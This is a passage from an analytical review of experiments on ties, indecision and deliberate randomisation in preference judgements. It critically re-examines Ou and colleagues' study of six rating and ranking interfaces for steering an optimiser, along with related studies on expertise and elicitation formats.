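Some people may also have wanted the chance device to decide. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate this wish from indecision. Among people with the suspicious pattern, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, and about a third behaved as though they preferred to randomise. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations. Since about half of all participants showed the pattern, incomplete preferences better explain the behaviour of roughly a quarter of the whole group.

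### Giving different answers on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015; final version 2017) found in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* that people sometimes deliberately change their answer when a question is repeated. Analysts often attribute such changes to carelessness or uncertainty. Agranov and Ortoleva gave 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, ten choices between two gambles and repeated them in two ways. They first spaced the repetitions far apart and gave no warning. Later, they asked seven of the questions three times in a row and told the students so in the instructions.

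When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90 per cent of people changed their answer to at least one question. When the repetitions came in a row, 71 per cent did. Almost all of these changes occurred in four "hard" questions, where each gamble had its own attraction. In one of these, the first gamble gave a three-in-four chance of $1.90 and a one-in-four chance of $3.85, while the second gave equal chances of 80 cents and $4.70. The second was worth 36 cents more on average, but 48 per cent of people switched between the two when they saw the question three times in a row. In another question, one gamble was worth only 2.5 cents more on average but was never worse on any roll of the die, and at most 6 per cent of people changed their answer. People could evidently detect a tiny improvement, so the hard questions were hard because of the trade-off and not just because the gambles were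 close in value.

In a final questionnaire, 79 per cent of those who had switched answers when a question was repeated in a row said they had done so on purpose, mostly to hedge or diversify. Only one person gave indifference as the reason. In one of the distant repetitions of each question, participants could also choose a simulated coin flip for five cents, and 29 per cent bought it at least once. Someone who is indifferent has little reason to pay for the flip, since they can pick either gamble for free.

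Decision times support the idea of a plan. When a hard question appeared three times in a row, the median times were 7, 2 and 2 seconds. The later answers took no longer than repeats of questions with an obviously better gamble, so people were not thinking the problem through again. The same people were almost perfectly consistent on the easy questions, which random clicking can't explain. In an ordinary log, though, contradictory answers given in two seconds would look like random clicking.

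The results also held for larger stakes and other kinds of choices. With stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students changed their answers. So did 16 of 47 when choosing between payments at different dates, and 24 of 57 when choosing between ways to divide money with others.

Deliberate switching is also consistent with complete preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva explain it with a model in which a person has several utility functions and values each gamble by the most pessimistic of them. Such a person can rank all gambles, but may prefer a mixture of two gambles to either one because the mixture is never very bad under any of the utility functions. In another theory, the same conflict between utility functions can make the two gambles incomparable.

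Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation contributes. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, found that most people chose to randomise in most questions, over ranges of values too wide for a single point of indifference to explain. *Difficult Decisions* sets limits on what very general kinds of complete preferences can explain. Choices that didn't fit standard expected utility usually fell outside those limits too, and behaviour suggesting incomplete preferences was associated with deliberate randomising. By contrast, Adeney's experiment in *Motivating Mixtures* found that random variation in choice explained most mixing, and incomplete preferences only a small share.

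Whether people hedge also depends on how their answers are used. In the laboratory, one randomly drawn answer determined the payment, so participants could spread their risk by varying their answers. A rater whose answers train a system faces no such lottery. They might still alternate between two styles because they want the system to keep offering both, but we can't tell from these experiments how common that is.

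### Asking people directly

Nielsen and Rigotti let people report indifference and incomplete preferences separately. Their 639 online participants compared gambles whose payoff depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know". Nielsen and Rigotti then used an algorithm to estimate each participant's preferences, and paid participants according to what it predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. The estimate excluded "I don't know" answers. Participants were in a position similar to a rater's, because each answer mattered only through what a model learned from it.

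Of these participants, 39 per cent said "I don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 7 per cent of their comparisons. Across all participants, about 3 per cent of answers were "I don't know" and 4.5 per cent were ties. People could tell the two answers apart. When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent called them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know. In a further test with 200 people, the researchers hid some of the amounts. When two otherwise identical gambles contained the same unknown amount, 93 per cent still reported a tie. When they contained two different unknown amounts, 51 per cent reported a tie and 36 per cent said they didn't know.

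People also tended to report ties between similar gambles and to answer "I don't know" when the gambles were further apart. The main example, a shorter summary against a more complete one, resembles the second case because the outputs differ in kind rather than slightly in degree.

Nielsen and Rigotti checked participants' answers with a test related to the small-improvement test. If someone can't compare a gamble with a reference gamble, they should not prefer the reference to a better version of the first gamble. When people stated a strict preference between the reference and the improved gamble, it went in the right direction 87 per cent of the time for pairs they had called incomparable and 89 per cent for ties. This supports the view that people answered sensibly, but it can't distinguish incomparability from indifference, because the check ignored cases where people still stated no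 preference after the improvement, and the full test relies on those cases.

The participants also answered every question in a forced-choice version. The overlap between what people said and what they did depends on whether one looks at questions or at people:

- **Questions.** The comparisons that drew the most "I don't know" answers were also those where other people most often reversed a stated preference. The correlations were 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of questions. Close comparisons could raise both rates, but this is still the best evidence that the answer reflects real difficulty.
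- **People.** Among those who ever said "I don't know", 94 per cent reversed at least one stated preference. Among all participants the figure was 95 per cent, so using the answer did not single out people who reversed.

Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that reversals reveal incomplete preferences that people are unaware of, which would bring the share of people with incomplete preferences to 98 per cent. Ordinary noise could produce such a figure. People reversed 14 per cent of their stated preferences, and each person stated about 44. If each preference had an independent 14 per cent chance of being reversed, 99.9 per cent of people would have at least one reversal.

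Forced choice also made people less consistent. Transitivity failed in 4.0 per cent of forced choices. When people could also call two options equal or impossible to rank, it failed in 1.7 per cent of strict preferences, or 3.3 per cent after counting ties. Of the failures under forced choice, 29 per cent involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or impossible to rank, but so did 22 per cent of the transitive choices. Missing preferences and ties therefore explain some of the inconsistency, but not most of it.

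Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the low use of "I don't know". Of those who never used it, 91 per cent said that they always preferred one gamble, and fewer than 1 per cent said that they distrusted the algorithm. The share of people who used it depends heavily on the task, and rose to 76 per cent when some amounts were hidden or deliberately complicated. Rates in the earlier studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review range from about 10 per cent, where the experimenter decided for the undecided, to 87 per cent, where people could mark rows in a price list as unsure.

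### How ties enter a preference model

Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model has an older alternative, by Rao and Kupper in 1967, in which a rater calls a tie whenever the difference they perceive, including noise, falls within a fixed margin. Davidson's model instead gives ties their own share of the probability. If *d* is the score gap $r_A - r_B$ and *ν* is the general tendency to report ties, then

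$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}$$

Ties are most likely when the gap *d* is zero and become rarer as it grows, so a tie, unlike an "I don't know", is evidence that two scores are close. Suppose 100 people compare two summaries, and 48 prefer A, 12 prefer B, 6 call them equal and 34 don't know. If the analyst leaves out the 34, Davidson's model gives a gap of ln(48/12) = 1.39, with *ν* = 0.25. The table shows the result if the analyst records them as ties instead.

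| Method | Gap without the 34 | Gap with the 34 as ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, each tie split evenly | 1.22 | 0.75 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| Davidson, this pair alone | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Davidson, *ν* fixed at 0.25 by other pairs | 1.39 | 0.85 |

With only one pair, Davidson's model can fit the extra ties by raising *ν*, so they don't distort the score gap. In practice an analyst fits one *ν* to many pairs, and the model can then fit an unusually high number of ties in one pair only by making that pair's scores nearly equal. A score gap of 0.85 implies that 70 per cent of those who choose would pick A, although 80 per cent actually did.

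The error of treating "I don't know" as a tie would be worst between options that differ a lot, where Nielsen and Rigotti found the most such answers. In human-in-the-loop optimisation, the optimiser would count a false tie between two distant settings as evidence that they are equally good, and its uncertainty about this would fall, even though the rater had given no information about either.

Leaving the 34 out also assumes that, if they had a view, they would divide as the others did. But the people who could decide may care more about one feature, such as length, and then their answers are weak evidence about the 34. An analyst can at least keep the "I don't know" count for each pair, so that nobody mistakes a gap of 1.39 based on 66 answers for one based on 100.

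### What each state predicts for decision time

Raters can answer quickly when they recognise a tie, for example when two summaries differ only in a comma. They should be slow on a near-tie, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. When a preference is missing, they could be fast or slow. One rater might keep weighing the missing name against the extra words, while another sees that more thought won't help and presses "I don't know" at once.

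The average response times in Nielsen and Rigotti fit slow deliberation, but only weakly. People took 8.8 seconds to report a strict preference, 9.7 to report a tie and 10.5 to answer "I don't know", but no difference from strict preference was significant at the 5 per cent level. These figures exclude comparisons of identical gambles, where quick ties are most likely. The averages could also hide a mixture of long deliberation and quick opting out. When the same people had to choose in comparisons they had marked "I don't know", they took 7.7 seconds, almost the same as the 7.6 seconds they took where they had reported a strict preference.

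Time alone therefore can't identify the state. Combined with a repeat of the same pair and a slightly improved version of A, it gives more distinct predictions:

| State | Time | Same pair again | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised tie | Fast | Tie again | A+ preferred |
| Near-tie | Slow | Choice may change | A+ chosen somewhat more often |
| No preference, rater deliberates | Slow | Choice may change, or "I don't know" | Often still no preference |
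| No preference, rater gives up | Fast | "I don't know" again, or an arbitrary choice | Often still no preference |

These predictions assume that the rater notices the improvement and doesn't just remember the earlier answer. Someone who varies their answers on purpose can also produce the pattern in the last row, since the students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment switched in about two seconds once they had decided to mix their answers.

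## A controlled study of six rating and ranking interfaces

The experiments on ties and indecision mostly used gambles and small payments. Ou and colleagues recorded similar signals from people steering a system by judging its outputs. They recruited 635 people from 25 countries through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and analysed data from 360 of them. Each person used one of six interfaces for one of two tasks, with 30 people in each combination.

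Half the participants worked on the news summaries described earlier, which came from BART, a small language model by today's standards. The other half adjusted the colours of photos to their own taste, using a system that varied brightness, contrast, saturation, colour temperature and tint. Everyone completed three articles or three photos. Each began with four fixed rounds before the optimiser took over, and had a limit of twenty rounds.

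The six interfaces were a single slider, a pair with a tie button, four sliders at once, a ranking of four outputs without ties, the same ranking with ties, and a "labelled ranking" with five boxes from "Terrible" to "Excellent". The researchers proposed the labelled ranking themselves and expected it to do best. They analysed the behavioural signals and either the raters' scores or the latent utility that the optimiser inferred from rankings. After each task, raters answered six questions, four of them about satisfaction.

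Ou and colleagues recommend pairs when speed matters, and they recommend the labelled ranking as the best of the list formats. Their tables support only part of this and contradict the text in several places.

### Filters and optimisers

The filters removed 43 per cent of the people recruited. The minimum time per round, three seconds for summaries and one for photos, affects the analysis of decision time because a single faster answer excludes the person entirely. Suppose a careful rater has a 2 per cent chance per round of seeing at once which of two photos is better and clicking within a second. Over 27 rounds, nine for each of three photos, that rater would have a 42 per cent chance of being excluded.

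Hardly anyone can rank four photos in a second, so the filter probably removes more people from the quick formats. This would raise the average time for pairs and make the gap between pairs and rankings look smaller than it is. The filter also removes some of the fast decisions that, according to the drift-diffusion model, are most informative about strong preferences. Ou and colleagues don't report how many people each filter removed from each interface, so the size of the effect is unknown.

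The interfaces also used different optimisers. The slider formats used one that learns from scores, pairs used one that learns from comparisons, and the three rankings shared an extended version of the comparison optimiser. Ou and colleagues tested all the optimisers on four mathematical functions with between 5 and 20 settings, and each did better than random search. They say this check ensured equal performance, but optimisers that all beat random search can still perform very differently from each other.

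The comparison-based optimisers also show the current best output again in every round. A rater judging pairs therefore sees one new output per round after the fourth round, and a rater ranking four outputs sees three new ones. Raters read a familiar summary faster, so the repetition also affects decision times. Comparisons among the three rankings are the cleanest because all three use the same optimiser and show the same number of outputs.

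### Time, rounds and moves

For pairs and lists, Ou and colleagues fitted models that allow for each person's usual level. The model for time works with its inverse, so a positive coefficient means a faster answer. Converted back into seconds, the coefficients give these values for a typical rater:

| | Summaries, per round | Summaries, per item | Photos, per round | Photos, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
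| Pair | 40 s | 19 s | 7 s | 3.4 s |
| Labelled ranking | 67 s | 17.5 s | 22 s | 5.5 s |

Ou and colleagues conclude that pairs are faster per round but not per item. This holds for summaries (p = 0.46), but their table shows that pairs of photos were also faster per item (p < 0.001). This is probably because reading takes up most of the time with summaries, so four take somewhat less than twice as long as two. Photos need only a glance, so sorting and dragging take up a larger share of the time. A longer decision time in the text task therefore mostly reflects having more text to read.

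Raters took about as long over one summary as over a pair (p = 0.17), although a pair contains twice as much to read. Ou and colleagues count the longer time per item against the single slider and say that comparison speeds up decisions. But some of the work in a round, such as looking back at the article, doesn't depend on the number of summaries, so it adds more time per item when raters see one summary than when they rank four. The photo results are better evidence against the slider, since rating one photo took longer than comparing two.

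Raters with the single slider also went through more rounds than those with pairs (p = 0.007 for summaries and 0.023 for photos) or four sliders (p = 0.028 and p < 0.001). Ou and colleagues treat fewer rounds as better performance, but the single-slider raters may have continued because they had seen so few outputs. They saw one per round, so at most 20 by the end, while a typical rater with a list had seen about 28 summaries after seven rounds.

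Those p-values are also too low. The test for the number of rounds compares every task in one group with every task in the other and counts how often the task from one group took more rounds. The published statistic of 4,900 and effect size of 0.21 fit 90 tasks in each group, so the test treats each person's three tasks as if three different people had done them. If differences between people account for half the variation, the p-value rises from 0.007 to about 0.06. The time tests appear to treat even rounds within the same task as independent.

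Ou and colleagues report no difference in the number of rounds between pairs and rankings with ties. Their table shows no difference for summaries, but for photos raters used more rounds with pairs (p < 0.001). A typical rater in the pair and list formats stopped after about seven rounds of summaries, so the optimiser had chosen the outputs in only three of them.

The evidence on moves is weaker than the conclusions suggest. Ou and colleagues say that the labelled ranking needed fewer moves than the other two rankings. For summaries, a typical rater made 5.1 moves per round with labels, 5.4 in the ranking without ties and 5.3 in the ranking with ties. Only the difference between the labelled ranking and the ranking without ties, a third of a move, was significant (p = 0.047). For photos, raters made about 4.7 moves in all three formats. If there were no real differences, four independent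 comparisons would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 19 per cent of the time.

The number of moves can't vary much in this design. Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, used the labelled ranking for 3D models, and raters had to drag each of four blocks from a corner into a box. If the blocks also started outside the boxes in this study, everyone needed at least four moves, and only about one move per round was a correction. The two rankings without labels also closed gaps automatically. A rater who put one summary in first place and another in fourth would see the fourth-place summary jump to second, which could prompt an extra move even if the rater hadn't changed their mind.

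Ou and colleagues suggest that raters made fewer moves with labels because they could tie more freely. The photo task doesn't fit this explanation, because raters tied four times as many pairs in the labelled ranking as in the ordinary ranking with ties but made the same number of moves.

### A ranking has more room for ties

In both tasks, raters tied more pairs in the ranking with ties than in the pair format (p = 0.002 for summaries and p < 0.001 for photos). Ou and colleagues take this as a sign that lists help people express indifference. But ranking four items gives raters six chances to tie per round, while comparing a pair gives them one, so the same tendency to tie would produce six times as many ties per round.

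The results differ when the ties are divided by the number of pairs judged. The table uses values for a typical rater, calculated from the models.

| | Tied pairs per task | Pairs judged per task | Share tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries** | | | |
| Pair with a tie button | 1.8 | 7 | 25% |
| Ranking with ties | 3.2 | 44 | 7% |
| Labelled ranking | 7.0 | 40 | 17% |
| **Photos** | | | |
| Pair with a tie button | 0.6 | 9.5 | 6% |
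| Ranking with ties | 2.2 | 47 | 5% |
| Labelled ranking | 9.0 | 54 | 17% |

For summaries, raters tied a quarter of pairs when they had a tie button but only 7 per cent when they ranked. For photos, the two shares were almost the same. The claim that lists draw out more indifference therefore comes from how ties were counted. The shares are approximate, because each is one model's estimate divided by another's and excludes pairs that the rater left open with "I don't know", but these problems are too small to explain a threefold difference.

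Even the adjusted shares aren't directly comparable. After the fourth round, a pair always contains the current best output and a challenger, and the two may be close in quality. A ranking also includes comparisons between challengers. Ties in a ranking are linked too, since tying A with B and B with C also ties A with C.

The labelled ranking produced more ties than the ordinary ranking with ties, and the labels are a more likely reason than the number of pairs or boxes. Both interfaces show four outputs, so they have the same number of pairs, and if raters placed outputs at random, five boxes would produce fewer ties than four places. With labels, someone who finds C slightly better than A may still think both are "Good" and put them in the same box, whereas an ordinary ranking with ties would record C above A. A tie in the labelled ranking can therefore mean only that the rater put two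 outputs in the same class, not that they were indifferent between them. An analyst who treats these ties as equality will lose small but real preferences.

The four-slider interface produced about as many tied pairs of summaries as the ordinary ranking with ties (p = 0.96). If the scale is fine-grained, two sliders rarely stop at exactly the same point by accident, so raters either lined them up on purpose or left several at their starting positions. The number of ties alone doesn't show whether raters meant to rate the summaries as equal or made little effort.

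### Where ties go when a ranking forbids them

The most informative comparison is between the two ranking interfaces that differ only in whether they allow ties. For summaries, raters ticked "I don't know" about six times as often when they could not rank items as tied (coefficient 1.831 on a logarithmic scale, p < 0.001). The 95 per cent interval is wide, from about twice to 18 times as often. A typical rater ticked it about once in six tasks with ties allowed and about once per task without them.

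Raters who couldn't mark ties had no reason to be less certain about news summaries than raters who could. Their extra "I don't know" answers must mostly come from people who would have called two summaries equal if they had been able to. The "I don't know" count in a ranking without ties therefore mixes indifference with incomplete preference.

The effect is less certain in the photo task. Raters ticked "I don't know" about twice as often when they could not give ties, but the interval runs from slightly less often to five times as often (coefficient 0.759, *t* = 1.651, p ≈ 0.10). Ou and colleagues state the result in their discussion without limiting it to summaries. The effect is clear for summaries and only possible for photos, but the two estimates don't differ significantly from each other, so the data don't show that photos are an exception.

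Raters who couldn't tie summaries probably ordered most of the pairs they would have tied. When the ranking allowed ties, a typical rater tied about three pairs per task. Those who couldn't tie ticked "I don't know" only about 0.9 more times per task, which accounts for less than a third of the missing ties if each extra tick replaced one tied pair. Raters may not have meant the order they gave the remaining pairs, and those pairs can't be identified from the ranking or the "I don't know" count.

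A displaced tie also gives the optimiser less information than an ordinary one. Suppose a rater thinks A and D are equally good, C is better and B is worse. With ties allowed, the system discards the comparison of A with D but uses the other five. If the rater puts D in the "I don't know" box instead, the system also loses the comparisons of D with B and C, although the rater had a clear opinion on both.

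With photos, raters who compared pairs ticked "I don't know" about seven times as often as those who used the labelled ranking (p < 0.001). Both formats allowed ties, so a missing tie button isn't the only thing that leads people to choose that answer. With summaries, the two groups hardly differed.

Raters also scored, from 0 to 100, how much "I don't know" had helped them express themselves, and these scores only partly matched how often they used it. In the photo task, the pair group ticked it about 1.3 times per task and scored it 47 on average, while the labelled-ranking group ticked it about once in five tasks and scored it 22. But the group with four photo sliders ticked it even less often than the labelled-ranking group and still scored it 41. With summaries, the group that couldn't record ties ticked it six times as often as the group that could, but scored it only 8 points higher,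 a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.20). Some people may value having the answer available even if they rarely need it.

### The middle of the slider

A rater using a slider can express doubt by ticking "I don't know" or by leaving the handle in the middle. Ou and colleagues compared how often people did each and found no significant difference (p = 0.219). They take this as confirming earlier work that treats a midpoint rating and an incomplete preference alike, but the lack of a significant difference in frequency doesn't establish that the two are equivalent.

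The test ranks people by the size of the difference between their two counts, then adds up the ranks in each direction. The published figures correspond to sums of 239.5 and 390.5, which add up to 630, the total for 35 people. With so few people, the test can miss even a sizeable difference. The interval for the effect runs from −0.55 to 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it includes both no difference and a strong tendency to use one answer more than the other.

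Ou and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 0.638, which means the data are about 1.6 times as likely if the two counts are the same as if they differ. Someone who began with even odds would end up only 61 per cent confident that the counts are the same. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to define a range of negligible differences and then find that the interval for the difference lay entirely within it.

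Raters could centre the slider exactly as often as they tick "I don't know" and still mean different things by the two answers. For example, a rater could centre the slider for five average summaries and tick "I don't know" for five confusing ones. The description of the test is also puzzling, because it lists the single slider and the ranking without ties as the formats compared, but the ranking has no slider.

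Ou and colleagues' advice to provide separate controls for indifference and incomplete preference is sounder than this test. They argue that people easily misuse a central position. The advice makes little sense if the midpoint and "I don't know" are interchangeable.

### Ratings, inferred utility and the outputs themselves

Ou and colleagues report that the labelled ranking led to higher ratings and higher latent utility than every other interface in both tasks. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the labels count as scores, from "Terrible" (lowest) to "Excellent" (highest). Ou's thesis has trend lines for the same data, which show how each measure changed over the course of a task.

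| | Summaries, start to end | Photos, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratings** | | |
| Single slider | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Four sliders | 0.49 to 0.52 | 0.27 to 0.62 |
| Labelled ranking | 0.53 to 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| **Inferred utility** | | |
| Pairs | 0.58 to 0.39 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ranking without ties | 0.28 to 0.67 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| Ranking with ties | 0.25 to 0.74 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
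| Labelled ranking | 0.27 to 0.70 | 0.37 to 0.59 |

The differences that Ou and colleagues report between interfaces are close to the gaps at the start of these lines. For photos, they put the single slider 0.123 below the labelled ranking and the four sliders 0.183 below it, and the lines start 0.13 and 0.19 apart. At the start, the optimiser hadn't done anything and every group was judging outputs from evenly spread settings, so better optimisation can't explain those starting gaps.

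The scale is a more plausible cause. The sliders ran from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", while the boxes had labels such as "Fair" and "Good". People may be more willing to call a mediocre photo "Fair", which is in the middle of the scale, than to drag a slider that far. By the end of the text task, the labelled ranking was only 0.02 ahead of the single slider. It kept a larger lead with photos, but ratings from the four sliders rose faster.

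The trend lines also show that a negative number in the published table means the other interface was below the labelled ranking. For inferred utility in the text task, the number for pairs is +0.229, so the pair group was higher, although the paper's text states the opposite. The two other rankings didn't differ significantly from the labelled one (p = 0.78 for the ranking without ties and 0.39 for the one with ties). With photos, the table puts the labelled ranking ahead of the other three formats, but its trend line ends below all of theirs.

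These comparisons of inferred utility are all weak evidence. Each optimiser builds its own scale from the rater's answers. After seven rounds, it has at most seven comparisons from a rater using pairs and 42 from a rater using rankings. With little data, its estimates stay close to their starting values, so a higher value for one format may reflect more data rather than better outputs. Inferred utility is also calculated from stated choices, so it isn't independent evidence that those choices were right.

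The quality scores for the summaries can be used to check the ratings because they don't depend on the rater's answers. Ou and colleagues used ROUGE, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the machine's version, and BLEU, which measures how many of the machine's words appear in the human one. Ratings rose over the rounds (p < 0.001), but the three versions of ROUGE (p = 0.50 to 1.00) and BLEU (p = 0.55) did not change significantly. The paper's text reports a significant change in one version of ROUGE, but its table gives p = 0.495 for that change.

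The raters may have been right even though the scores stayed flat. The task was to shorten the article without losing its meaning, and the summaries became shorter (p < 0.001), so keeping the same overlap with fewer words is an improvement. Both scores also compare each summary with a single human example, so a good summary that used different words would score lower. But raters may instead have become more generous as they got used to the outputs or wanted to finish, and the published analysis can't be used to tell whether the ratings rose for these reasons or because the summaries improved.

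The signs in the table also raise a problem for the claims about which interface produced the best summaries. Ou and colleagues write that the labelled ranking did better on length than pairs and the ranking without ties, and better than four sliders on one version of ROUGE. If the table uses the same sign convention throughout, the other format did better in all three comparisons, with shorter summaries or more overlap. Only these three of the 25 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, and the differences are small. The safest conclusion is that the interface made little difference to the measured quality of the summaries.

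For photos, the scores measure how far the colours moved from the original. Most of these scores changed over the rounds, which shows the system was responding to something. But a brighter photo isn't necessarily better, so the scores can't confirm the ratings.

### Satisfaction

The satisfaction score combines raters' answers to four questions about whether the final result matched their expectations, whether it satisfied them, whether the system had improved through feedback, and whether they could have done better alone. Ou and colleagues conclude that people were more satisfied with lists than with pairs. The table supports this for photos, where the ranking with ties scored 64 and pairs scored 58 (p = 0.029). For summaries, however, pairs scored higher than the ranking with ties, at 69 to 59 (p < 0.001).

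The confusion seems to come from one number, the mean for the ranking with ties in the summary task. The text gives 73.67, but two separate models in the table give 59.3, and the sign of the test statistic fits the lower value. The text and table also disagree about the single slider. The results section says that satisfaction with summaries was not significantly higher with pairs, but the table gives p < 0.001 for this comparison, and the discussion calls the difference significant. For photos there was no clear difference (p = 0.26). As with the number of rounds, these tests appear to count each person three times.

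Higher ratings did not reliably come with higher satisfaction across interfaces. In the photo task, ratings were clearly higher with the labelled ranking than with the four sliders, but satisfaction was almost identical, at 60 and 61. This is consistent with the labels raising the scores without changing how much people liked the photos. In the summary task, satisfaction was 9 points higher with the labelled ranking than with the four sliders (p = 0.024), although its lead in ratings was not significant (p = 0.17).

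Inferred utility and reported satisfaction diverged most for the group that compared pairs of summaries. Their inferred utility fell from 0.58 to 0.39 over the task, which would normally suggest that the system was getting worse, yet they reported the highest satisfaction of any group in the text task. They may have liked the simple interface, or the optimiser may have misjudged their preferences from so few comparisons. The satisfaction questionnaire asked about the final result, so it is more direct evidence of what raters thought of that result, but it can't show whether the summaries improved during the task.

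Raters also scored how clear their feedback had been. With photos, the labelled ranking scored 83 and pairs scored 69 (p < 0.001). With summaries, the scores were 75 and 76. The raters' own impressions therefore support the claim that labels help people express themselves only in the photo task.

### From groups to one rater

These results compare averages between groups of different people, so they can show how an interface changes behaviour but not whether an individual's decision time or moves help verify that person's ratings.

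In the photo task, the labelled-ranking group took 22 seconds per round and felt that they gave clear feedback, while the pair group took 7 seconds and felt that their feedback was less clear. These averages don't show whether slower answers are clearer within a group. For example, if raters in the pair group took 5 seconds when they were sure and 9 when they were not, and those in the labelled-ranking group took 18 and 26, slower answers would be the less certain ones in both groups, even though the slower group felt clearer overall. The opposite pattern would also fit the averages.

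To test the link, an analyst has to relate decision time to the answer in each round, separately for each person. Ou and colleagues allow for differences between people in many of their models, but each model relates a single signal to the interface or the stage of the task, and none uses decision time to predict whether a rating will hold up.

Such a test could use the datasets and analysis scripts that Ou has published from the thesis, which include those for this experiment. The photo task looks the most suitable, because the response times include no reading and the same settings should always produce the same picture. Since the optimiser behind the rankings keeps showing the current best output, the labelled-ranking data may contain many photos that the same person judged more than once. An analyst could check whether raters had taken longest to give the labels they later changed.

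## Other studies of people steering an optimiser

In the six-interface study, raters ended a task early by pressing "I'm satisfied". Ou and colleagues used the same button in their 2023 study of expertise. Raters who were bored, or who had decided that the system would never succeed, had to press it too. Participants apparently received a fixed sum for finishing, so stopping early also raised their hourly pay. Pressing the button is therefore weak evidence that a rater was satisfied.

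### Expertise, satisfaction and quality

The expertise study tested whether people who know more about a task get better results from an optimiser. Ou and colleagues analysed results from 60 people, 20 each for news summaries, photos and 3D models. In the 3D task, participants tried to reduce the number of flat faces in a model while keeping its appearance. Everyone used the labelled ranking. The researchers scored participants on self-rated skill, work experience and how recent that experience was, then divided each group of 20 into thirds. They compared the top third ("experienced") with the bottom third ("novices").

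They conclude that novices reached expert-level quality, while people with more expertise ran more rounds, stated their preferences more explicitly and were less satisfied. The behavioural results are less consistent than this conclusion suggests.

| Experienced raters compared with novices | Summaries | Photos | 3D models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time | Slower (p = 0.051) | Faster (p = 0.041) | Faster (p < 0.001) |
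| Rounds | Same (p = 0.95) | More (p = 0.008) | Same (p = 0.75) |
| "I don't know" answers | Fewer (p = 0.08) | More (p = 0.15) | Fewer (p = 0.023) |
| Ties | Fewer (p = 0.26) | More (p = 0.015) | Fewer (p = 0.24) |
| Moves | More (p = 0.062) | Same (p = 0.59) | Same (p = 0.52) |

Experienced raters ran more rounds only in the photo task. The test for this difference again counts each person three times, and the correction used for the six-interface study raises its p-value from 0.008 to about 0.06. The claim about explicit preferences is based on fewer "I don't know" answers for 3D models and more ties for photos, but each pattern leaned the other way in at least one other task.

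"Experienced" is also relative here. Each third had only six or seven people, and nobody in the photo or 3D groups called themselves an expert. Only four of the 20 people in the 3D group rated their skill above novice, so the top third must have included some people who did not rate themselves above novice.

The evidence that novices did as well is strongest for summary length. The novices' summaries averaged about 53 words, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups runs from 2.5 words shorter to 2.1 words longer. But neither length nor the word-overlap scores changed reliably over the rounds. If the optimiser wasn't improving the summaries by these measures, a rater clicking at random might have matched both groups. Ou and colleagues discuss a random rater but didn't test one. Equal scores may mean that novices' judgements are good enough, or that nobody's judgements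 made much difference. The colour scores again can't show which group ended up with better photos.

The difference in satisfaction is the most reliable result, because that test counts each person once (p = 0.001). But satisfaction can't be used as a measure of quality, since it differed between groups whose outputs scored about the same. Part of the gap may come from asking participants whether they could have done better alone, which a skilled photo editor may well believe about a photo that would delight a novice. The experienced group was less satisfied, but its inferred utility was slightly higher (by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, p = 0.042).

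Ou and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to experienced people noticing more flaws and continuing to look for something better. They contrast this with satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for stopping at the first option that is good enough. Their explanation is plausible for the photos, but a high round count could come from either a demanding rater with good photos or an ordinary rater with a poor optimiser. In the other two tasks, experience made no visible difference to the count.

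### Speed, effort, liking and outcome

Most of these studies have no independent measure of what the rater wanted. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by inventing the preferences. They gave 50 crowd workers a description of an imaginary job seeker and asked them to choose between job offers for that person. The offers differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. The description came from a formula, so the researchers could calculate how good each offer was.

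Participants had one minute with each of three formats. In pairs, they compared a new job with the best one so far. In ranking, they inserted each new job into a growing list. In clustering, they picked one best job and sorted the others into good and bad.

Participants gave about 15 answers a minute with pairs and eight to ten with ranking or clustering. Most found the effort acceptable in all three formats, though slightly more people thought ranking took too much effort. They most often felt that the system understood their preferences when they used pairs. But when the researchers asked which format they would want in a decision-making tool, they put ranking first most often and clustering last. The jobs they reached were about equally good in all three formats.

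People therefore preferred a format that was slower, felt slightly harder, left them feeling less understood and didn't get them a better job. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that people liked seeing earlier jobs next to the new one. Ranking had clearly beaten pairs in simulations with artificial raters, but not with people. The test, with one minute and three attributes, may have been too easy to show a difference. Since every session ended when time ran out, the number of rounds measured speed rather than satisfaction.

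Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the system to choose among 75 ways of controlling rush-hour traffic, and decided for themselves when to stop. One gave 22 answers with pairs and 8 with ranking, and the other gave 20 and 12. Each spent more than twice as long on whichever format came first, probably because they knew the options by the second session. They arrived at the same solution with ranking but at different ones with pairs, despite the extra rounds. Two people are too few to show which format is better, but their sessions illustrate why an analyst shouldn't compare round counts between formats, or session lengths between a person's first and second attempts.

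### Better results with less control

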